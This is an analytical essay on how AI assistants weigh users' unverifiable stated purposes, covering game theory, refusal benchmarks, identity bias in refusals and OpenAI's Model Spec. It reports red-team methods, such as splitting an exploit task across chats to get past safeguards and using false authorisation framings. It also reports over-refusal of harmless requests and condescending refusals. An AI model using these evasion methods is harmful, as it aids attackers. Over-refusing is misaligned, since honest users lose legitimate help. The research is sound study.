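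These results have several limits. The users are simulated. Most readers found most of their messages natural, but readers seldom agreed on which ones weren't. Models did the grading. On usefulness, the grader agreed with two human checkers on 72% and 79% of checklist items, about as often as the checkers agreed with each other (78%). On harm, the researchers relied on an earlier check of the same scale, which used a different grader. Newer models have since replaced many of the models tested.

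CarryOnBench's main limitation is that every user in it is honest by design. A model that believed every story would do well on usefulness, and the benchmark can't show how often real users' explanations are true. But the harm ratings show roughly what a liar could get by telling the same stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 would usually give a liar little that was harmful, while Qwen3-Next-80B would usually give something harmful.

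### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. "I'm a nurse", typed in a chat, fits the definition. Cheap talk can still be informative. If a friend tells you which café she is walking to, you can believe her, because she gains nothing by sending you to the wrong one. Cheap talk becomes less reliable when the speaker and the listener want different things.

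Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to $\theta$, but the speaker wants one higher by a fixed amount $b$. For an assistant, $\theta$ could be how much detail about a drug a particular user should get, from 0 for general safety advice to 1 for full clinical detail, and $b$ would be how much more the user wants.

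Users can't credibly report $\theta$ exactly, because they would exaggerate and the assistant would learn to discount what they said. But a rougher statement can be credible. Suppose that users with $\theta$ below some cut-off $x$ say "an overview will do" and the rest say "I need the specifics". The assistant gives each group the amount of detail that is right for it on average, which is $x/2$ for the first group and $(1+x)/2$ for the second. Users will sort themselves this way only if someone exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two replies. The amount he wants, $x+b$, must therefore lie halfway between them:

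$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

If $b$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and what users say about their needs is both true and useful. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, the cut-off is 0 or less. Every user then has a reason to ask for the specifics, so the assistant learns nothing from the request.

Most people who ask about statins want roughly what the assistant wants to give them, so it can generally believe what they say they need. A poisoner wants something the assistant would never knowingly give him, and he will say whatever would get a nurse an answer. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how far the speaker's wishes differ from its own, but an assistant usually doesn't know the mix of motives among the people it talks to.

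Suppose again that 1,000 people ask for a fatal dose and 20 of them are dangerous. At first the assistant ignores what people say about their jobs, so the dangerous users have little reason to lie, and 300 honest users and 2 dangerous ones happen to say they are nurses. Fewer than 1% of the people who make the claim are dangerous, compared with 2% of everyone who asks. A developer who noticed this might have the assistant give the dose to anyone who claims to be a nurse. All 20 dangerous users will then make the claim, and about 6% of the people making it will be dangerous. A claim that suggested a user was safe while the assistant ignored it is now a mild warning sign. If every honest user learns to make the claim too, the share returns to 2% and the assistant learns nothing from it.

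A company can make a claim harder to fake by checking it outside the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. Within a chat, fluent professional language used to be some evidence that a user worked in that profession, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to write like a nurse.

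The consistency of a user's explanations is still worth checking. Someone who claims to be a nurse, then a novelist after the first refusal and a worried daughter after the second, could be all three, but this pattern is much more common among people trying out excuses than among other people. The assistant can reasonably give the latest explanation less weight than if it had come in the opening message.

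### Using a purpose without believing it

A stated purpose can help an assistant even if it may be false, because it narrows down the help the user needs. The marketing student needs to know Instagram's rules on parody, how parody accounts label themselves, and what makes the singer's style recognisable. She doesn't need messages that would persuade fans to send money. If the assistant gives only the help her purpose requires, a scammer who told the same story would get little that is useful for a scam.

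CarryOnBench partly supports this approach. Follow-up messages that explained a purpose without asking again led to replies about as useful as messages that did both, but raised harm ratings by less than half as much (0.32 points compared with 0.84). This may be because an explanation alone lets the model work out what would help, whereas a repeated request steers it back toward the original wording.

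Anthropic reports that, in a test of covert political influence campaigns, Claude Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

This doesn't work if the honest purpose requires the dangerous detail, as with the nurse's question about a fatal dose. The assistant has to weigh the possible harm instead, and the user's explanation will rarely change the result much.

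Another argument for taking people at their word is that a liar bears some of the responsibility for what follows. If a man with a forged lease and a convincing story gets a locksmith to open a flat, and then robs it, most people would blame the locksmith much less than if he had known the man was lying. An assistant that gives reasonable help to someone who has deceived it is in a similar position.

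This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't reduce the flat owner's loss. The comparison also understates the developer's responsibility. A locksmith deals with one customer and may never have seen a forged lease, whereas a developer sets a rule for everyone who tells the story and knows that some of them will be lying. The liar's responsibility should therefore count most when the possible harm is modest, as when a student says an essay is only for practice and then hands it in, and very little when a stranger could die.

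### How recent models do in long conversations

AI companies now test their models with simulated users who persist. At Anthropic, policy experts write a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The company reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. These tests don't include the separate safeguards, such as automated monitoring, that Anthropic runs alongside the model in its products.

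In child safety tests, Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests, but without added instructions it behaved appropriately in only 84% of long conversations (give or take 6 points). With the standing instructions Anthropic gives it on claude.ai, it behaved appropriately in 100% of them. The single-request and long-conversation tests use different material and standards, so length alone doesn't explain the gap between 99.9% and 84%. But the long conversations evidently revealed failures that the single requests didn't, and the standing instructions corrected those failures in this test.

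Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

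Anthropic (2026) reports better results on its Transparency Hub. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, behaved appropriately in 99% of long conversations in which a simulated user sought help with election misinformation or voter intimidation, compared with 93% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With claude.ai's standing instructions, the figures were 98% and 87%. Anthropic also found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal sooner in conversations than previous models had.

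OpenAI uses a stricter measure for GPT-6 Astra. An attacking model adapts to each reply over several turns and gets a fixed number of attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's earlier models. The test is hard to pass because small failure rates accumulate. A model that resists 99% of attempts will fail at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), so a user who keeps starting again has a good chance of getting unsafe help from a model whose refusals are partly random.

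Splitting a request across separate conversations is harder to counter. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to help build working attacks on software with known flaws. When the testers stated their goal, the safeguards blocked the request. In ten sessions, they broke the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes for a flaw or explanations of how it works, and never told the model the target or the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps.

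Fable 5.1 couldn't have judged the whole task in these cases, because no single conversation contained it. Companies can look for such patterns across conversations. OpenAI has a system that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A model that tried to solve the problem alone by refusing each innocent part would also have to refuse every student and programmer who asked for the same things.

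## Which honest users are wrongly suspected

Honest people arouse suspicion when they write what a dishonest person might write. A security researcher asks whether an attacker could exploit a piece of code, because her job is to repair it. A woman who has just taken her blood-pressure tablets twice by mistake asks how many would kill a person, but is too frightened to say why. The woman's request would be clear if she explained what had happened, but the researcher's is ambiguous however she words it, because repairing a flaw and attacking it both start with finding it.

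An honest user's writing style can also arouse suspicion. A tenant who is still learning English asks, "I get deposit back or no?" She doesn't understand the words "forfeit" and "pro rata" in the answer, so she repeats her question word for word because she doesn't know how to rephrase it. She may also leave out "please" and "could you" and seem curt.

An autistic man reads that he should take a tablet with food, and asks what counts as food. The assistant replies that a snack is fine. He asks how large the snack should be, and how long before the tablet he should eat it. "With food" is vague, and some autistic people find it hard to act on an instruction when they have to guess its limits. His questions resemble those of a sealion, who meets every answer with another question, but he will probably stop once he has a rule he can follow.

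People with unpopular opinions can also be wrongly suspected. A man who thinks his town should take no more refugees might ask how much the council spends on them. He may want support for his view or want to find out whether he is right, but the accurate figures are the same either way.

A rule can single out non-native speakers without mentioning them. Suppose an assistant treats anyone who asks the same question three times as a troll. Suppose also that 1% of native speakers and 1% of non-native speakers are trolls, and that 60% of trolls in each group repeat themselves this much, compared with 4% of honest native speakers and 12% of honest non-native speakers. The rule then flags honest non-native speakers three times as often as honest native speakers. About 13% of the native speakers it flags are trolls, compared with about 5% of the non-native speakers, so repetition is weaker evidence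 of trolling when the speaker is non-native.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants mistake honest users for trolls. Researchers have instead measured over-refusal, where an assistant declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) calls XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 harmless prompts, the first benchmark for this. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

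Jordan ran both tests and several others on six models in August 2026, using only a hard subset of OR-Bench. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains openly harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench (hard subset) | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model alone | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
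| Claude Opus 5, with its filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

XSTest has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes these models. They still refuse some harmless prompts in the harder sets, but people seldom send prompts this tricky, so these refusal rates don't estimate how often models refuse everyday questions. Models that refused more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts mostly refused more of the harmful HarmBench prompts too.

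Claude Opus 5 has two rows because a separate classifier can stop a request before the model finishes answering it. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the classifier accounted for about three quarters of the refusals. Testing the model alone can therefore miss most of the refusals an honest user encounters.

A model's added filters can block far more harmless requests than the model itself refuses. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, without its extra filters, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them on its own and 0.34% with claude.ai's standing instructions. *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models simulate environments in text, triggered those filters. Fable 5.1 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 each refused 41% of its items, nearly always with a notice about cybersecurity restrictions. Some of the items may have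 touched on real attack techniques, but the benchmark tests ability, and only Claude models gave such refusals.

Anthropic acknowledges that its filters will keep blocking some harmless uses, "out of an abundance of caution", while it works on their accuracy. The filters have improved since the earlier Claude Fable 5, which refused 80% of the *GlobeBench* items. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions.

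*RefusalBench* examines biology more closely, with 47 protein-design tasks. Each task has three versions that use different proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any model ought to refuse, and tested 19 models in May 2026. These are the refusal rates for seven of them.

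| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Toxins and controlled organisms | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

A model's refusal rate alone doesn't show how well it separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. Mistral Large 3 had a low refusal rate, but it also answered nearly all the openly harmful requests. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of ordinary biology requests more than doubled, and refusals of dangerous ones couldn't rise because they were already at 100%. Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and very little ordinary work, so a developer doesn't always have to accept more of one error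 to reduce the other.

Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting the first column from the second, which puts Grok first, at 78.7 points. This counts every refusal in the second column as correct, which is questionable. One request in that column asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and antidotes can work that way. Some scientists who make such requests would also be honest users whom the model wrongly refused.

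### Whether it matters who the user seems to be

In these tests, the wording of the request causes the wrongful suspicion. Other experiments keep the request the same and change who appears to be making it.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short self-introduction. They chose requests that the model refused only some of the time. GPT-3.5 refused to give right-wing arguments to conservatives 44% of the time and to liberals 76% of the time. For left-wing arguments, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. A liberal student who wanted the best case against her own side, perhaps for a debate, was therefore more likely to be refused than a conservative who asked for the same argument.

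GPT-3.5 also refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other groups, when they asked for restricted information such as how people cheat on tests. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, at consistently high rates too. These gaps are less certain than the political ones because each group consisted of just five introductions written by ChatGPT, and two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could lead to significantly different refusal rates on the same kind of request.

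Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions when the biography included both traits, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

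Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users. One refusal told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude treated this user as unable to understand, rather than as acting in bad faith, but it still withheld an answer that it gave to other people who asked.

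A user's dialect can reveal a background that the user never mentions. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. Annotators marked fewer of the African American English tweets as offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably written in. Knowing something about the speaker made their judgments fairer, so hiding a user's background from a model won't always make the model fairer.

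A newer experiment seems to point the other way. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Refusals were rare when the instruction was in African American English and stated no identity. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

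Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation for African American English, which is that removing the biography seems to account for the drop. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the man who said he was Black, 116 to the dialect version, and 95 to plain standard English with no biography. Singlish, the English of Singapore, did go lower, with 16. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all conditions were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so Gemma may often have failed to recognise half a sentence as a task. The other model, Qwen 3 VL 8B, did not refuse anyone.

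The remaining disparity is still unfair, since a single word about race changed how often the same request succeeded. But these experiments used old or small models, so they don't show how the leading models of 2026 treat the same people.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. The hearer may doubt the speaker's honesty or competence. One of her main examples comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Robinson suffers terribly as a result, but Fricker thinks the jury also wrongs him by refusing to treat him as someone who can know things and tell them to others.

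An assistant can wrongly suspect an honest user without being prejudiced. Suppose it refuses to tell a real nurse the fatal dose of a sedative because it can't check her story. If it would refuse anyone else who told the same story, she is unlucky but can't fairly complain of prejudice. She could complain if the assistant told the dose to nurses who wrote polished English and refused those who didn't. The experiments on stated identity test for such prejudice directly by changing only who the speaker claims to be.

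The idea also applies only to testimony, so it doesn't cover the tenant who asks about her deposit, because she hasn't told the assistant anything it could disbelieve. But if a statin patient reports that his legs ache and the assistant blames the pain on nerves because he has sounded anxious for six messages, he is in much the same position as patients whose doctors don't listen.

It is harder to say whether a machine can be prejudiced. For Fricker, prejudice resists evidence because the prejudiced person has some emotional stake in it, and a language model may have no such stake. It may be more accurate to say that a model reproduces the effects of other people's prejudices, such as those of the annotators in Sap's study. Blame then falls on the people who build and sell the model, though this distinction matters much less to the patient.

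Fricker is most concerned with prejudice that follows a person from one area of life to another. This concern applies more strongly to machines than to people. A dismissive doctor affects the patients of one surgery, but if a clinic, a bank and a school all build their assistants on the same model, a user whom the model tends to disbelieve will face the same treatment in all three.

The first harm to wrongly suspected users is lost information. Zheng and colleagues found that models initially withhold most of what an honest person with an alarming question needs. Trying again doesn't reliably help. When Jordan resubmitted harmless prompts that a model had refused, the model usually refused them again.

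Many wrongly suspected users also receive a moral judgment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 16 models refused 200 harmful requests. Most of the models justified their refusals by calling the request wrong instead of citing their own rules or limits. They often offered a safer alternative, but made less effort to spare the user's feelings. Those requests were harmful, so the judgments may have been fair, but a model that misreads a harmless request will probably use the same language. A woman who accidentally took her tablets twice may then be reproached when she needs the number of a poisons helpline.

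### Who pays for each mistake

A user whom an assistant wrongly suspects is harmed by the mistake but usually knows about it, and can complain, explain herself or try a different model. When an assistant wrongly trusts a user, the person harmed is often outside the conversation. For example, a woman whose former boyfriend gets help finding her new address never sees the chat, so she can't object to it. A developer who judges a model by its users' ratings will therefore hear a lot about needless refusals and almost nothing about harm to people outside the conversation.

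Protecting third parties is a strong reason to withhold some information, but it doesn't justify being curt with the tenant or the man asking what counts as food.

Wrongly suspecting a user can also harm other people. If a filter blocks a security researcher's request for help with a flaw, the flaw stays in the code, and an attacker who finds it can use it against anyone who runs the software.

Sometimes the user is also the person at risk. Without standing instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.7% of Anthropic's harmful test requests, compared with 97.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Many of the replies that failed concerned illegal drugs. In one, the model refused to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and some of them might protect a person who was going to inject anyway. With claude.ai's standing instructions,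 the model responded safely to 99.5% of the harmful requests but also refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

A filter for abusive language can harm the same group by being too strict or too loose. It protects Black users from racist messages, but the bias that Sap's team measured would also make it remove harmless posts by Black users. Loosening the filter lets more of those posts through, but also more racist messages.

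The threshold for acting on a suspicion depends on the relative sizes of the two harms, not on who bears them, so a rule can meet it even if its mistakes fall mostly on a few people. Overall error rates can also hide this. In the example of the rule against asking three times, suppose one honest user in ten is a non-native speaker. The rule then wrongly flags 4.8% of all honest users, which is close to the 4% rate for native speakers. The 12% rate for non-native speakers shows up only if the developer measures each group separately.

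## What AI companies tell their models about users' intent

A company that builds an assistant has to decide what the assistant should presume about users, what evidence may change that presumption, and how the assistant should then respond. OpenAI gives detailed answers in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version, published in May 2024, included a rule to assume best intentions, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

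### What OpenAI presumes, and what changes it

In February 2025, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI meant a section called "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason a model might have for refusing. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* adds that the assistant should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. The chain of command ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. A hunch that the user is a troll isn't an instruction, so when a user asks "What is your evidence for that?" for the fourth time, the assistant should presumably answer as it did the first time.

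The October 2025 version also explains what assuming best intentions means. The assistant should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should read their requests as having a positive purpose. Without evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that they lean slightly towards kindness, truth and human flourishing. OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample requests and replies, and in several of them the right reply depends on what the user intends.

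| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A user types only "legal insider trading" | Explain how company insiders may lawfully trade | The words have an innocent reading |
| A shop owner asks how shoplifters work | List common methods, without detailed instructions | The stated aim is to prevent theft |
| Someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre | Calculate it | The user mentions no plan to build one |
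| Someone asks for the same volume in order to buy enough explosives | Refuse, and don't give the volume either | The user has announced a plan |
| A father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate | Give general arguments for the other side, but none tailored to him | A manipulator could pose as the person he wants to influence |
| A user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope | Offer support and a crisis line, not a shop | The user may be in danger |

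The two bomb questions have the same answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, which anyone can work out from a school textbook. OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse the second user because helping would implicitly endorse what he plans to do. It also rejects the compromise of declining to help with a bomb and then giving the formula for the volume of a sphere.

People seldom claim a bad purpose falsely, which is another reason to take an announced plan seriously, even though refusing the formula won't stop anyone from building a bomb. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask how shoplifters avoid getting caught plan to steal, that 5% of those planning to steal say so, and that one in 10,000 of the others says so as a joke. Someone who announces a plan to steal is then 83% likely to mean it. If one in 1,000 of the others jokes about it, the figure falls to 34%, which is still far above 1%. Silence lowers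 the probability only from 1% to 0.95%, because most people who plan to steal don't say so.

A user who states a harmful purpose may be refused help, but an innocent purpose carries much less weight. For the most dangerous material, such as precise instructions for making a drug or a weapon, OpenAI allows no exception for research, history or any other good cause. Milder categories do have exceptions. For instance, an assistant may describe extreme gore in a scientific or artistic context. Withholding the most dangerous details whatever the stated purpose makes sense when nobody can check the user's claim, although honest specialists have to get those details somewhere else.

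OpenAI addresses deception most directly in the example of the father. It considers what would happen if anyone could get tailored political persuasion by claiming to be its target, and removes the reward for lying. The assistant doesn't try to find out whether the man really is a 41-year-old with two daughters. If he is, he loses a little, because he wanted someone to test his own beliefs and gets arguments written for a general audience.

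### Questions about purpose

OpenAI wants the assistant to comply when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. It also says the assistant should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The assistant would therefore violate this rule if it asked the first user with a question about bombs whether he means to build one.

OpenAI doesn't explain this ban at length, but the reasons are fairly clear. A question like that stops only people who are willing to admit to a crime, insults everyone else, and shows users which answer will get them through.

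By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling models to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about a user's goals, and to ask for clarification where appropriate. In one sample exchange from the October version of its guidance, a user asks for the private phone number of Toronto's mayor. The assistant refuses, but invites him to say why he wants to reach her so that it can suggest an official channel, though no answer would get him the number.

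The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. "What are you working on?" can be an offer to tailor the answer or a disguised interrogation. It becomes an interrogation if the assistant would have helped without asking and refuses because of the reply. A reader can't tell from one transcript whether the assistant would have helped without asking, so a developer would have to test the model with and without the question.

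### What follows from a bad purpose

When a user reveals a bad purpose, OpenAI wants the assistant to withhold the help without shaming the user for asking. The assistant may explain that the plan is illegal, describe the possible consequences, or suggest alternatives. If someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the assistant should decline to help with the forgery and offer help with an appeal, because getting the claim paid is a legitimate goal.

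A user who writes "I want to shoot someone" hasn't requested anything, so the model has nothing to refuse. OpenAI prefers that the model suggest talking to someone the user trusts or seeking professional support, and it treats a bare "I can't help with that" as a minor fault.

OpenAI also tells the assistant not to take it upon itself to enforce the law or morality. The company runs automated monitoring for that, and after human review it may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It accepts that some people will pose as shop owners to get shoplifting tips, and calls this human misuse rather than a fault in the AI. Its remedy is to act against the user's account under its usage policies. OpenAI has the model judge the message, giving the user the benefit of the doubt, while the company, which can see more, does much of the judging of the person.

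The assistant should mostly avoid debating how its higher-level rules apply to what it is doing. OpenAI tells it not to, whether the user offers a clever interpretation or warns that thousands will die if it refuses. This helps protect against users who persist in trying to manipulate it, but a careless model could apply the instruction too widely. When the marketing student objects that Instagram permits parody accounts, she is offering a fact that may change which rule applies to her request. If she argued instead that the ban on scams doesn't cover her scam, the assistant could decline to discuss it.

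### The October 2026 version

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. It calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

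Faithfulness to intent means working out what a person is trying to achieve, while illicit intent means that the aim is harmful. A model can get better at working out people's aims without getting better at recognizing harmful ones, which would make it more useful to a scammer. OpenAI therefore limits faithfulness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users direct the model's work only within boundaries set by OpenAI and developers, and that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does.

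A new part of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what someone wants. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers the new guidance on memory and context the most interesting change for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new texts, writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should adjust to a user's history but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request, or give away private information.

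Memory of past chats could help an assistant a great deal in recognizing bad faith. A user who has asked about ward routines and drug charts for six months is more likely to be a nurse than one who first mentions nursing while asking about a fatal dose. But memory can also make a mistaken suspicion last longer. If a user once joked about poisoning his boss, and the assistant stored the joke as a fact about him, he might get wary answers about his own medicines for a year without knowing why, whereas in a single chat he could scroll up and see what he had written. A patient liar can also build up a history on purpose, so even six months of nursing questions shouldn't lead the assistant to answer every request.

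OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as his decision not to send it. OpenAI wrote this about paternalism, but it also applies to suspicion. An assistant that decides a user doesn't really want evidence, and stops providing any, has also replaced his words with its own guess.

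Mowshowitz regards the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several reasons lead to the same reply. Such examples don't show which reason matters. Suppose a sample user asked for a nerve-agent recipe and said he wanted to kill his neighbours. Either the recipe or the plan would justify refusing, so a model trained on the example could learn to react to either one. The older pair of bomb questions is much better because only the user's plan changes between them.

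This is a serious criticism by OpenAI's own standard. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described the examples as usually involving hard prompts near an important decision boundary. An easy example still shows the tone OpenAI wants, but it doesn't help with the self-described nurse, whose request is difficult because the considerations conflict.

### How closely models follow the text

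*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The March article gives several reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right replies for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. Overdetermined examples would make that last problem worse.

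OpenAI has also measured how often its models comply with the Spec as a whole, reporting 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures predate the October 2026 version. They cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could score 87% and still handle questions of intent badly. *SpecEval*, a 2025 study, also reports significant gaps between developers' published guidelines and their models' behavior.

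### Judging the reply instead of the user

Two months before the October 2025 version, OpenAI described a training method that makes a model's guess about the user less important. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) criticises the older approach, in which models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it. That approach works poorly for dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, because a model that misjudges the user makes a large mistake, such as giving a poisoner a full answer or giving a nurse nothing.

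Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's written safety policies before replying. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a higher reward. The reward penalises unsafe replies in proportion to how severe the harm could be. It is higher for replies that help the user, either directly by answering the question or indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative.

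A simplified version shows why this favours a middle course. Let $h$ be a reply's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each from 0 to 1, and let the reward be $h \times s$. The scores below are invented examples for three replies to the question about a fatal dose of a sedative.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fatal dose and how to give it | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
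| Refuses and adds nothing useful | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains the signs of an overdose, what to do about one, and who can check a dose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The third reply is by far the best whether a nurse or a poisoner asked. The model doesn't have to determine which of them is asking, and if it slightly misjudges a reply's safety, it reveals a little too much rather than everything.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, which had been trained to refuse. The safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts, made less severe mistakes, and were substantially more helpful. Human and automated graders both preferred them. The GPT-5 and o3 comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differed in many other ways.

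Later results suggest that users' stories still affect how models respond. In simulated conversations run by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini gave harmful replies more often after the user offered an innocent explanation, though the scoring accounts for part of the increase. A story that nobody could check shouldn't have made much difference if the model had judged only what its replies would let someone do.

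The method still requires somebody to decide how unsafe a reply is, which depends partly on who is likely to read it. A dosing table that is routine on a hospital ward is dangerous on a public website. Scoring replies one at a time also can't detect a harmful task that someone has split among several chats, since each reply may deserve its high score. And when the nurse's honest purpose requires the dangerous detail, even the best available reply won't give it to her.

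*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, but changes refusals to include an explanation and a constructive alternative. This is more cautious than replacing refusals, because developers who trust the existing boundary can keep it. Honest users who are refused still get some help.

### Other companies

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz says OpenAI mostly writes rules for how its models should act, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October 2026 Spec widened this difference, partly because the company removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance.

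A rule such as "never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse" is easy to state and fairly easy to test, but it may work poorly in a case nobody foresaw. A model that relies on good character instead can adapt to such a case, but users have a harder time predicting what it will do or showing afterwards that it treated them unfairly.

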